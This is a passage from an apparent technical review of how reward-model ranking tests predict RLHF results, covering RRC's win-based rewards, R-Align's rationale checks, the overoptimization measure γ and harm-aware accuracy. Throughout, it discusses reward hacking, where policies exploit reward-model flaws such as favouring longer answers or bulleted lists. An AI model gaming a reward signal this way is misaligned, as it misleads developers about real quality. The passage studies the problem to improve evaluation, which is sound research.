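Wen and colleagues found a related pattern when they varied which responses appeared in the test pairs. Accuracy best predicted PPO's results when the pairs compared a high-quality response with a mediocre one, and best-of-N's results when they compared a mediocre response with a poor one. The researchers suggest that PPO changes the policy more, so more of its responses are high-quality and the reward model's mistakes on these matter more.

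#### Responses missing from the test

A test can also miss harmful errors because it contains no responses like those the policy generates. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, a developer who tested the five trained reward models only on UltraFeedback responses would have picked the 0% model, which had the highest accuracy on those responses but produced the worst policy. The researchers report that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy tend to cause reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's flaws.

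Testing on the starting policy's responses does not fully solve the problem, because the policy's responses change during training. When Wen and colleagues did this, the rank correlation between accuracy and PPO results rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and for best-of-N it fell from 0.75 to 0.64.

The effect of rare scoring errors depends on how long training lasts. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores make almost no difference to the trained policy if the affected responses are improbable enough, but the probability limit falls exponentially with training time. In their simplified setting, with response features of length 1 and the largest possible scoring errors, the responses' total starting probability must be below about 5 in 10 million to guarantee that the policy's probabilities change by at most 1% in one unit of training time. For two units, it must be below about 2 in 100 billion.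 Above these limits, the errors may still be harmless, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that researchers have attributed the weak link between benchmark scores and RL results to reward models that generalise poorly or rely on spurious features. For example, a preference for long answers may barely lower a reward model's score on a test whose responses are all of similar length. However, RLHF doesn't always make answers longer. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on Nvidia's reasoning models, that RLHF made responses less verbose and improved reasoning.

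A tester can often tell slow training from overoptimization by plotting the proxy reward alongside an independent measure of quality. If the reward model's scores are too close together, both curves rise slowly, and longer training may help. With overoptimization, the curves diverge, and longer training will probably make the policy worse.

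## Why do generative reward models lose part of their ranking lead in reinforcement learning?

Generative reward models often beat discriminative ones on ranking tests, partly because they can reason in writing before they choose. In RRC, Wang, Zhu and colleagues examined how much of this lead carries over to policies trained with these models. They built one reward model of each type on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the same 40,500 preference pairs from HelpSteer3. The generative model was clearly more accurate on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They then trained the same Llama-3.1-8B policy with GRPO against each reward model, and repeated the comparison with 8B reward models.

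| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Discriminative, 3B | 30.5 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 52.3 | 42.6 |
| Generative, 3B | 31.4 | 7.8 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Discriminative, 8B | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Generative, 8B | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |

At 3B, the generative model's policy scored higher than the discriminative model's on every benchmark, but only by 0.1 to 2.2 points. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a lead of 0.9 points could be chance. At 8B, the generative model's policy was ahead on two benchmarks and behind on three. The generative models did little better in RL even though they had also learned from the annotators' written feedback, while the discriminative models saw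 only the labels.

A small lead in win rate doesn't prove that generative models lost part of their ranking lead, because there is no rule for converting ranking accuracy into win rate. Wang and colleagues also found that generative models kept a lead in GRAM's PPO experiments. RRC's better evidence of a loss comes from changing only how the generative model's judgments are converted into rewards. With the same 3B reward model, this change raised the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.4 to 36.4.

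### What the verdict's probability measures

Developers usually get a reward for each response from a pairwise model by taking the probability of the verdict token, as in GRAM's reference-response score. If the model outputs its verdict immediately, this probability can take intermediate values, such as 0.6 for an uncertain verdict and 0.9 for a fairly certain one.

When a generative reward model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning mostly settles the verdict. If it ends by explaining that the first answer gives the real cause and the second doesn't, the model will almost certainly choose "A". The probability of "A" then shows little more than whether the verdict fits the reasoning.

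Wang and colleagues measured the verdict probabilities of a generative model that judges one response at a time. The probability was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%, leaving 11.7% in between. Their main experiments used pairwise models, but the same mechanism should apply to them.

GRPO can make such probabilities harmful. Suppose four responses all beat the reference, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97 (invented numbers). Their standard deviation is only 0.008, so the advantages are 0.90, −0.30, 0.90 and −1.51. Training then makes the policy less likely to produce the last response because the reward model gave it a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.99, a difference that may be unrelated to quality.

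Two further results suggest that extreme probabilities are only part of the problem. When Wang and colleagues removed the written reasoning, the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 31.4 to 32.4 with the 3B reward model and fell from 35.8 to 35.1 with the 8B one. Removing the reasoning probably also makes the verdicts less accurate, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of extreme probabilities. Wang and colleagues also had the 3B model reason about each comparison several times and averaged the probabilities, which restores intermediate values. The policy scored 30.1, no better than with a single judgement.

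A likely reason is that an answer's probability of beating the reference is different from how much better it is. An answer slightly better than the reference and one far better may both win every time. Repeating the comparison can't separate them, though comparing them with other responses can.

### Rewards from wins

The remedy in RRC, which stands for Ranking-based Reward Construction, works as follows.

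1. The policy samples a group of responses to one prompt, eight in the main experiments.
2. The reward model compares every pair, which takes 28 comparisons for eight responses. The order in which it sees the two responses is random.
3. In the voting version, the model judges each pair eight times and the majority decides.
4. If the verdicts contradict one another, an algorithm turns them into a consistent order.
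5. Each response receives 0.1 points for every response ranked below it.

The model's preferences can contradict each other because it judges each pair separately. It might prefer the pigment answer to the brief one by eight votes to none, the brief answer to the weather answer by seven to one, and the weather answer to the pigment answer by five to three. The algorithm accepts the most lopsided result first, then the next. Together, these two results imply that the pigment answer beats the weather answer, so the algorithm discards the five-to-three vote. Leaving out this step lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores by 0.6 points with the 3B reward model and 1.9 with the 8B one. Wang and colleagues justify the step with a proof about the Kemeny ranking, which is the ranking that agrees with the most votes overall, but accepting results one at a time does not always find that ranking.

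The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the group size, so 16 responses need 120 comparisons. A second version therefore compares each response only with a fixed set of anchors, responses that a reference policy generated before training. A response earns 0.1 points for each anchor it beats.

The table shows the results with the 8B reward models. The numbers of comparisons follow from the group size and the eight anchors.

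| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Comparisons per prompt | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative score | 33.2 | 7.4 | none | 8.2 hours |
| Verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | not stated | 10.5 hours |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 28 | 13.2 hours |
| Wins within the group, eight votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 224 | 15.2 hours |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 64 | 10.6 hours |
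| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 512 | 11.8 hours |

Anchors with voting raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.8 to 41.3 and the Arena-Hard v2 score from 7.8 to 11.2. The best Arena-Hard v2 score with verdict probabilities was 8.0, from the version without written reasoning. Some of the Arena-Hard gain could be due to chance, because the benchmark has only 500 prompts. But with the Llama policy, every version based on wins beat the verdict probability on all five benchmarks, which is hard to explain by chance.

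Extra computation doesn't explain the gain either. With the 3B reward model and the same number of queries, verdict probabilities combined with majority voting scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4 for wins within the group and 35.8 for wins against anchors.

For a group of eight responses, using anchors takes fewer comparisons than comparing the responses with each other only if there are three or fewer anchors. The main experiments used eight. Training was still faster with anchors, perhaps because a response can be compared with them as soon as it is finished, whereas a comparison within the group has to wait for the other response. Fixed anchors could also become too easy to beat. If all eight responses beat all eight anchors, every response earns the same 0.8 points, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

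No control in the main results trains on ranks converted from a discriminative model's scores. The conversion requires no comparisons, and such a control would show how much of the gain comes from ranking and how much from the generative model's better judgement. Ranking alone may bring some benefit, since the range of a reward model's scores can be unstable on open-ended tasks. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) proposes replacing absolute rewards with ranks in GRPO and similar methods for this reason.

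Another option is to judge each response separately instead of in pairs. Hu, He and colleagues train a generative model to do this in *CE-RM*, and they blame the gap between benchmark scores and RL results partly on the dominance of pairwise evaluation. *IRPM* (2026) also develops a model of this type. But the extreme probabilities that Wang and colleagues measured came from a model that judges responses separately, so the problem remains if the reward is still a token probability. A model that writes out a grade, as PaTaRM does, may avoid this problem.

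### Do wins measure gaps in quality?

Within a group, counting wins only partly makes the gaps between rewards proportional to the gaps in quality. Wang and colleagues argue that the gaps are proportional because a much better response defeats more rivals, but once the algorithm has put four responses in a consistent order, they always have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation 1.12, so the GRPO advantages are always 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the responses differ greatly or hardly at all.

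The table compares these with the advantages GRPO would compute if it knew the true quality of each response (the quality values are invented).

| True quality | Advantages from true quality | Advantages from wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.9, 9.8, 9.7 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 10, 9, 2, 1 | 1.12, 0.87, −0.87, −1.12 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 10, 1.2, 1.1, 1 | 1.73, −0.55, −0.58, −0.60 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

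In the top row, scoring responses by wins loses no useful information, because GRPO's division would hide how small the gaps are anyway. But wins also hide uneven spacing between responses. In the bottom row, one response is excellent and three are poor, yet the best of the poor ones gets a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. Training on true quality scores would make it less likely.

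The reward model's mistakes restore some information about the size of quality gaps, because it errs more often when responses are close. Suppose it picks the better response in 95% of comparisons when the four responses differ clearly, but in only 55% when they are close. The best response then averages 2.85 wins in the clear case and 1.65 in the close one, while the worst averages 0.15 and 1.35. Over many prompts, training therefore pushes close responses apart less. Majority voting weakens this effect by making the model's judgments more consistent. Yet voting nearly always improved AlpacaEval 2 scores, so this sensitivity to gaps is probably not the main source of the gain.

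Scoring responses against anchors preserves uneven gaps in quality better than counting wins within the group. Two similar responses tend to beat the same anchors and so earn the same reward, while a much better one beats several more. This advantage does not seem to matter a great deal, because anchors were not consistently ahead. Without voting, they scored 0.7 points higher than within-group wins on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B reward model and 0.6 points lower with the 3B one.

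A simpler explanation for the gain is that small differences in confidence don't affect the number of wins unless they change a verdict. In the earlier example, by contrast, a gap of 0.02 between two probabilities produced a gap of 2.4 between advantages.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Counting wins cannot help if the reward model picks winners for bad reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had nearly equal ranking accuracy. It split RewardBench 2 into pairs, so the scores here aren't comparable with the best-of-four scores.

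| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Accuracy on PPE's human votes | 65.2 | 65.1 |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, RewardBench 2 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, PPE's human votes | 36.9 | 62.4 |

Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO, using Qwen3-14B as the reward model in one run and RRM-32B in the other. The reward rose steadily in both runs. Average performance across general tasks, science, code and instruction following kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

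A reward model can choose the better answer for an unsound reason. In one example, a user says their presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and uses a bulleted list, and the other is a clinical paragraph about the amygdala. The reward model may correctly choose the sympathetic answer, but because of its list rather than its sympathy. This doesn't lower its score on a fixed test, but in RL the policy can learn to earn reward by adding lists to unsympathetic answers.

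#### How the rationale test works

The test needs a reference rationale for every pair. For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro merged three human reviewers' comments into one rationale. RewardBench 2 and PPE have only labels, so Gemini-3-Pro was given the winning response and generated an explanation of why it won. Gemini-3-Pro then extracted the decisive points from each reference and checked whether the reward model's rationale included them. A vague remark that one response is more detailed fails this check.

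Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict with a failed rationale spurious correctness. Their fidelity score is the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and a sound rationale:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts that are spurious).

On HelpSteer3 this gives 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B. On 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts, Gemini-3-Pro's checks agreed well with human ones (an F1 score of 0.90). But the people were checking whether two rationales matched, so this doesn't show that the reference contained the real reason for the preference. The references are most doubtful for PPE, where Gemini-3-Pro predicted only 62.7% of the votes but wrote an explanation for all of them. Gemini-3-Pro also has the lowest spurious rates of the models tested, between 1.6% and 5.6%, as expected since it wrote the references and graded the answers.

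Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found the same problem by comparing models' critiques with human ones from HelpSteer3. When a 7B reward model's verdict was correct, its critique was flawed 44% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lai and colleagues measured 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, so the rates depend heavily on the grader and are comparable only within one study.

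In mathematics, Wang and colleagues rarely saw a right answer with invalid reasoning. They attribute this to the many possible answers to a mathematics problem, which make a lucky guess less likely than in a comparison with two options. A reward model that identifies the real difference in half the pairs and guesses on the rest would score 75% on average, and a third of its correct verdicts would be lucky guesses.

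#### Training on reasons

Developers usually train generative reward models with RL by rewarding every correct verdict, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful check. R-Align gives a reward only if the verdict is correct and a second language model, GPT-OSS-120B, finds that the rationale matches the reference. Lai and colleagues compared the two training methods and used the resulting reward models to train Qwen3-8B, which averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks before this training.

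| Reward model | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious share, HelpSteer3 | Average of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| Trained on verdicts, 8B | 72.9 | 44.6 | 57.6 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons, 8B | 73.1 | 34.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts, 14B | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons, 14B | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

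Training the reward model on reasons, rather than on verdicts alone, improved the policy by 2.1 points at 8B and 2.3 at 14B. The 8B comparison is more convincing because its two reward models are within 0.6 points of each other in accuracy on all three ranking benchmarks. The policy's gain was uneven, with its score rising from 53.1 to 59.5 on Arena-Hard v2 and from 58.3 to 64.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, but falling from 30.3 to 26.9 on IFBench, a test of instruction following.

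Lai and colleagues report that the fidelity score correlated with the policies' averages at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the ranking benchmark, while accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. These figures include RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed. For the six reward models in the table, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity still correlates more strongly, but the one failed run accounts for most of the difference in the reported figures.

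In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with human reasons. They split annotators' comments into separate points and measured the share that a reward model also named. Training on verdicts alone lowered this share from 25% to 21%, while training on verdicts and reasons raised it to 37%. Under verdict-only training, reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% of those listed, as if the model had picked a winner first and justified it afterwards.

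In the RLHF test, the policy trained with the second model scored 69.1 on Arena-Hard v2's creative writing prompts, against 62.0 with the verdict-only model. On the hard prompts the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping confidence intervals. The second model was also more accurate (82.0% against 75.7% on JudgeBench), and its better verdicts alone could have produced the better policy, so the experiment is less direct evidence for R-Align.

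### Do the two explanations compete?

RRC changes how verdicts become rewards, whereas R-Align changes how the reward model reaches its verdicts. In R-Align's RLHF runs, a response earned +1 if the reward model preferred it to a reference answer, and −1 if not or if it was too long. These rewards did not use verdict probabilities, so saturated probabilities cannot explain why RRM-32B's policy collapsed. In RRC, the same reward model trained a better policy when rewards were based on wins instead of probabilities, an improvement that unsound reasons cannot explain. The effects of saturated probabilities and unsound reasons can therefore add up.

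Ranking could also speed up reward hacking by turning a consistent bias into a strong and stable reward. If a reward model is biased toward bulleted lists, a response with a list will win most of its comparisons and earn a high reward under RRC. Voting doesn't correct the bias, because the model makes the same mistake each time.

RRC's explanation better accounts for why generative models lose their lead over discriminative ones, because R-Align compares generative models only with one another. Discriminative models can also rely on lists or length, but they write no rationale that would reveal it. Unsound reasons would explain the lost lead only if generative models relied on them more than equally accurate discriminative models do, and neither paper tests this. RRM-32B's failure may also have other causes. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the Qwen3-8B policy, and Malik and colleagues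 found that a shared lineage can matter in PPO.

An experiment with four policies could measure both effects. It would train one reward model on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons, then use each to train two policies, one rewarded by verdict probabilities and the other by wins. If the effects are independent, making both changes should improve the policy by about the sum of their separate gains. Adding a discriminative model with its scores converted to ranks would show how much of the generative models' original lead remains.

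## Which changes to ranking tests make them better predictors of RLHF results?

Researchers can change a ranking test's responses or its rule for counting errors. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 designs for a mathematics test, most of which differ in their responses. Shang and colleagues kept the same responses but changed the rule, so that an error counts only if it is likely to mislead the policy in training.

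### Overoptimization as a single number

Kim and colleagues chose mathematics because answers are right or wrong, so annotator disagreement cannot explain a weak correlation between test scores and RLHF results. They measured each reward model's "degree of overoptimization", γ, and looked for a test that predicts it with little compute. They avoided choosing a test design directly by its correlation with PPO results because those results depend heavily on the training settings.

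To measure γ, a policy writes 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems. The reward model picks its favourite from larger and larger samples, and the tester fits Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula to the quality of the picks. This gives a curve g. A second curve, f, shows the quality when the gold standard does the picking. Then

γ = area between f and g / area under f.

A reward model that picks as well as the gold standard has a γ of 0, and one that picks at random has a γ of about 1. Kim and colleagues used two gold standards, a strong reward model and the correctness of the final answer. The figures here use correctness. For the policy MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, the 14 reward models they tested had γ values from 0.42 to 0.99.

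The name is somewhat misleading, because γ also counts slow improvement. Suppose the gold standard's gain is f(x) = x(1 − 0.2x), where x is the square root of the KL divergence and runs from 0 to 2.4. One reward model achieves half that gain at every point and ends at 0.62. Another achieves x(0.9 − 0.35x), which peaks at 0.58 and falls to 0.14. Both have a γ of 0.5, but only the second overoptimizes.

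Reward models with a low γ produced better policies. Kim and colleagues report an r² above 0.7 between γ and PPO results, where r² is the square of the correlation and ranges from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The r² was also high for best-of-64, as expected, because γ is itself calculated from best-of-N. The drawback is that measuring γ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model.

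### Which responses to include

The table shows six of the 16 designs. The PPO columns are calculated from the published scores of ten reward models for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and nine for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The γ column covers all 14 reward models, but only for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B.

| Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Counting rule | r² with γ | r² with PPO, MetaMATH | r² with PPO, Llama |
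|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o in three styles | GPT-4o in three styles | Share of nine pairs | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a mix of models | One pair | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from a mix of models | Must beat all nine | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Three, from a mix of models | Three, from a mix of models | All three must beat all three | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
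| Three, from a mix of models | Three, from a mix of models | Share of nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

RewardBench uses the design in the top row for mathematics, and accuracy on it predicts almost nothing. The preferred solutions are written by people, who skip steps, while the rejected ones come from GPT-4 without RLHF, which tends to be wordy. Human solutions average 219 tokens, against 407 for machine-written ones, so a reward model can get these pairs right by preferring short answers. A small reward model built on Pythia-1.4B got 95% of them right, but its best-of-64 picks were correct only 26% of the time, the lowest rate of the 14 models. After GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step, the small model's accuracy against the same rejected answers fell to 20%.

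The r² with γ was much higher when both the preferred and rejected responses were changed than when only one was. It was 0.18 with rewritten solutions and the old rejected answers, 0.25 with human solutions and rejected answers from a mix of language models, and 0.82 with both changes. Kim and colleagues conclude that preferred and rejected responses should differ as little as possible except in correctness.

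They also recommend taking the responses from many models. When all the rejected answers came from a single model, r² ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 depending on the model. Adding more rejected answers raised r² from 0.82 with one to 0.92 with three and 0.94 with nine. RMB also got better results with several losing responses per item, and Wen and colleagues found that, on a fixed budget, adding responses to each prompt helps more than adding prompts.

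Tests using one wrong answer rewritten in three styles predicted RLHF results much less well than tests using three wrong answers from the mix of models (r² of 0.21 versus 0.92). Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to diversity, but they also describe the restyled answers as artificially incorrect, whereas the mixed models made their own mistakes. Natural mistakes from just one model gave an r² of at least 0.50, so the artificial errors probably account for part of the gap.

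### A warning about the target

The last two designs in the table use the same responses and differ only in how they count errors. If one wrong answer scores above all three right ones, the strict rule fails the whole item, while the lenient rule gives credit for six of the nine pairs. The strict rule tracks γ more closely (0.94 against 0.89) but predicts PPO results less well (0.74 against 0.83 for MetaMATH-Mistral-7B). Kim and colleagues suggest that best-of-N depends on identifying the top response exactly, while PPO depends more on a stable signal than on a precise order.

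They cite Goodhart's law and advise test makers to monitor the degree of overoptimization (γ) without making it the goal. That is sensible because they measure γ with best-of-N, so a test tuned to match it would be tuned to best-of-N. The evidence for a decline is weak, though, because with only ten reward models the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be chance. For the Llama policy, the difference is smaller, 0.78 to 0.82.

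The correlations may also be inflated, because the test and the PPO evaluation use the same 500 problems and the reward models range from very good to nearly useless. Without the two reward models that trained the worst policies, r² for the best design falls from 0.83 to 0.69 with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, and from 0.82 to 0.42 with Llama. A developer choosing among decent reward models should expect values closer to the lower figures.

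Kim and colleagues tested their design on code and safety with nine reward models, but only with best-of-16 sampling. The design predicted code results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. On safety, its r² was not significant, but its rank correlation exceeded 0.6. RM-Bench's correlation on safety was strongly negative.

### Which errors affect a policy

Shang and colleagues classify errors as harmful, benign or beneficial for policy-gradient training, the family of RL methods that includes PPO and GRPO. An error's effect depends on how probable the response is and whether the response scores above the policy's average.

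| Error | Effect on training | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | The policy can end up producing it | Harmful |
| A common bad response scores above average but below the best | The policy can get stuck on it for a long time | Harmful |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below average | It becomes rarer, which matters little unless it was one of the best | Usually benign |
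| A very improbable response gets a wrong score | Almost none | Benign |
| A common, mediocre response gets a low score | The policy moves past it to better ones sooner | Beneficial |

The second and last rows both follow from the proof that a policy can stall on a mediocre response. A common mediocre response gains probability while a rare best one loses it, despite its higher score. By the time the policy almost always produces the mediocre response, the gradient has nearly vanished.

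This assumes that raising one response's logit doesn't change the others. In a language model, the logits of similar responses tend to rise together. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre response need not slow training if it resembles the best one, but that it delays training even more if raising one's logit lowers the other's.

Stalling also occurred in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, when it was trained to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb and beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When each constraint earned half a point, the model could learn only the easier one. When it was rewarded only for satisfying both, it learned both in roughly half the runs. In the other runs it learned neither, because it produced too few fully correct responses to learn from.

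### Harm-aware accuracy

In practice a tester doesn't know the true quality of each response, so the full classification is out of reach. Shang and colleagues use the part they can check, which is whether a rejected response scores above the policy's average. Harm-aware accuracy counts an item as correct if

highest rejected score < the larger of (preferred score, policy's average score).

The tester estimates the average separately for each prompt by sampling responses from the policy and scoring them with the same reward model.

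Under harm-aware accuracy, the same reward model can get different results for different policies. Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response 0.4 and the rejected one 0.6, which ordinary accuracy counts as an error. If the policy's own responses to the prompt average 1.0, harm-aware accuracy counts the ranking as correct, because training would make both responses rarer anyway. For a weaker policy whose responses average 0.5, the ranking counts as an error because the rejected response is above average.

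The rule can be too lenient. If the preferred response in this example is excellent, the first policy learns to avoid it, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't penalize the reward model for this. A reward model that overrates everything the policy writes would also score well, because nearly all the rejected responses would fall below the inflated average.

Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to pairs the policy is likely to produce, using each response's probability adjusted for length, but this did not help consistently.

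### How well it predicts

The metric was tested on four policies, each trained with 13 reward models, using RLOO and three random seeds. ArmoRM was the gold standard for both the policies and the preference labels. The table gives rank correlations with the rise in gold reward, calculated from the published scores. The last two columns use 500 of the policies' training prompts.

| Policy | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts |
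|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −0.24 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.40 | −0.12 | about 0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.89 | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Harm-aware accuracy predicts RLHF results clearly better for the two Llama policies and makes almost no difference for the other two. For Qwen, the new rule changed the accuracy of only three reward models, by at most 0.4 points, apparently because the average scores of this base model were so low.

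Using the training prompts helped with every policy, and for OLMo and Qwen it mattered far more than the counting rule. But with 13 reward models, a rank correlation must have a magnitude of about 0.56 to be distinguishable from zero, and only the correlation of −0.89 reaches that. Shang and colleagues say that the correlation can still be weak and that robust evaluation of reward models remains an open problem.

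They also report regret, the share of the best available improvement that a developer loses by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy.

| Policy | Regret with RewardBench 2 | Regret with accuracy | Regret with harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28% | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 24% | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 25% | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6% | 3% | 3% |

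The two zeros are less impressive than they look because both come from a single reward model, which topped the harm-aware ranking for both Llama policies. The same model also topped the ranking for OLMo, where the policy trained with it was one of the three worst.

The choice of gold standard mattered more than the choice of metric. When Shang and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the gold standard for the smaller Llama policy, the correlation rose from −0.12 to 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and from about 0.4 to 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy. Part of the increase arises because five of the 13 reward models belong to the same Skywork series as the new gold standard, and those five trained the five best policies. Among the other eight, the correlation is 0.50 for ordinary accuracy and 0.67 for harm-aware accuracy. Harm-aware accuracy is still the better predictor,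 but how predictive any ranking test appears depends on which model judges the policies.

### One ranking, or one for each policy?

Among the 13 reward models, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward is an extreme case of policy dependence. Training with it produced the best OLMo policy but the worst policy from each of the other three models. The smaller Llama policy won only 0.9% of comparisons with its starting point after this training. No single leaderboard position could reflect the reward model's results across all four models. Its harm-aware accuracy was also nearly the same for the smaller Llama policy (85.0%) and OLMo (85.4%), despite the difference in training results.

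One reason may be that harm-aware accuracy uses the policy's responses only to set a threshold. The pairs come from other models, so the test can miss errors on responses that only this policy produces. Labeling pairs of the policy's own responses would make the test more thorough, but in Wen and colleagues' experiments this raised the correlation with PPO results only slightly.

Results from training reward models also suggest that the policy's own responses matter. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter reward model trained on responses sampled from the 1.7-billion-parameter policy it would later judge, and reports that this was critical for the best gains. Such a reward model is made for one policy, so its rank on a general leaderboard is of little use for predicting its RLHF results.

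Policy-specific tests lose some advantages of a shared benchmark, which lets developers compare hundreds of reward models on identical items and lets others check the results. When the score depends on the policy, two developers can get different rankings without either being wrong, and each has to repeat the test after changing the policy. The tests need only modest computation compared with RLHF training. Shang and colleagues sampled ten responses for each of 500 prompts, or 5,000 per policy, and reused them for all the reward models, while each of their training runs needed about 78,000 responses.

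Benchmark makers could keep some comparability by publishing results for several named policies. Developers could then look up the policy most like their own. Size is a poor guide to similarity, though, because OLMo and Llama had opposite results even though both have one billion parameters.

Some benchmark makers now check their rankings against trained policies before release. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two other data sets reached at most 0.09 with best-of-N and 0.14 with PPO. The new benchmark therefore predicts downstream performance better than the other two, but still weakly.

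### Short training runs

Another option is to skip the ranking test and train the policy briefly with each candidate reward model. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares four reward models this way, with 100 GRPO steps each and the same prompts, starting policy and settings. Unlike a fixed set of responses, a short run tests each reward model on responses that change as the policy trains.

Sampling without training can miss reward hacking that appears in PPO. Three of the baseline reward models in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) performed similarly in best-of-N with a Llama-3.2-1B policy. In PPO, two of the three quickly degraded through reward hacking, so even a fairly short run would probably have revealed the problem.

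A slower decline is easier to miss. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a reasoning reward model would have come out ahead if the run had stopped near the peak, but it was behind by step 460.

Response length can also warn of reward hacking. For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues trained the same policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest model, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest. The largest also produced the best Arena-Hard scores. The team found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily improve Arena-Hard results, and that vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. Length is easy to record, but it reveals only one kind of hacking.
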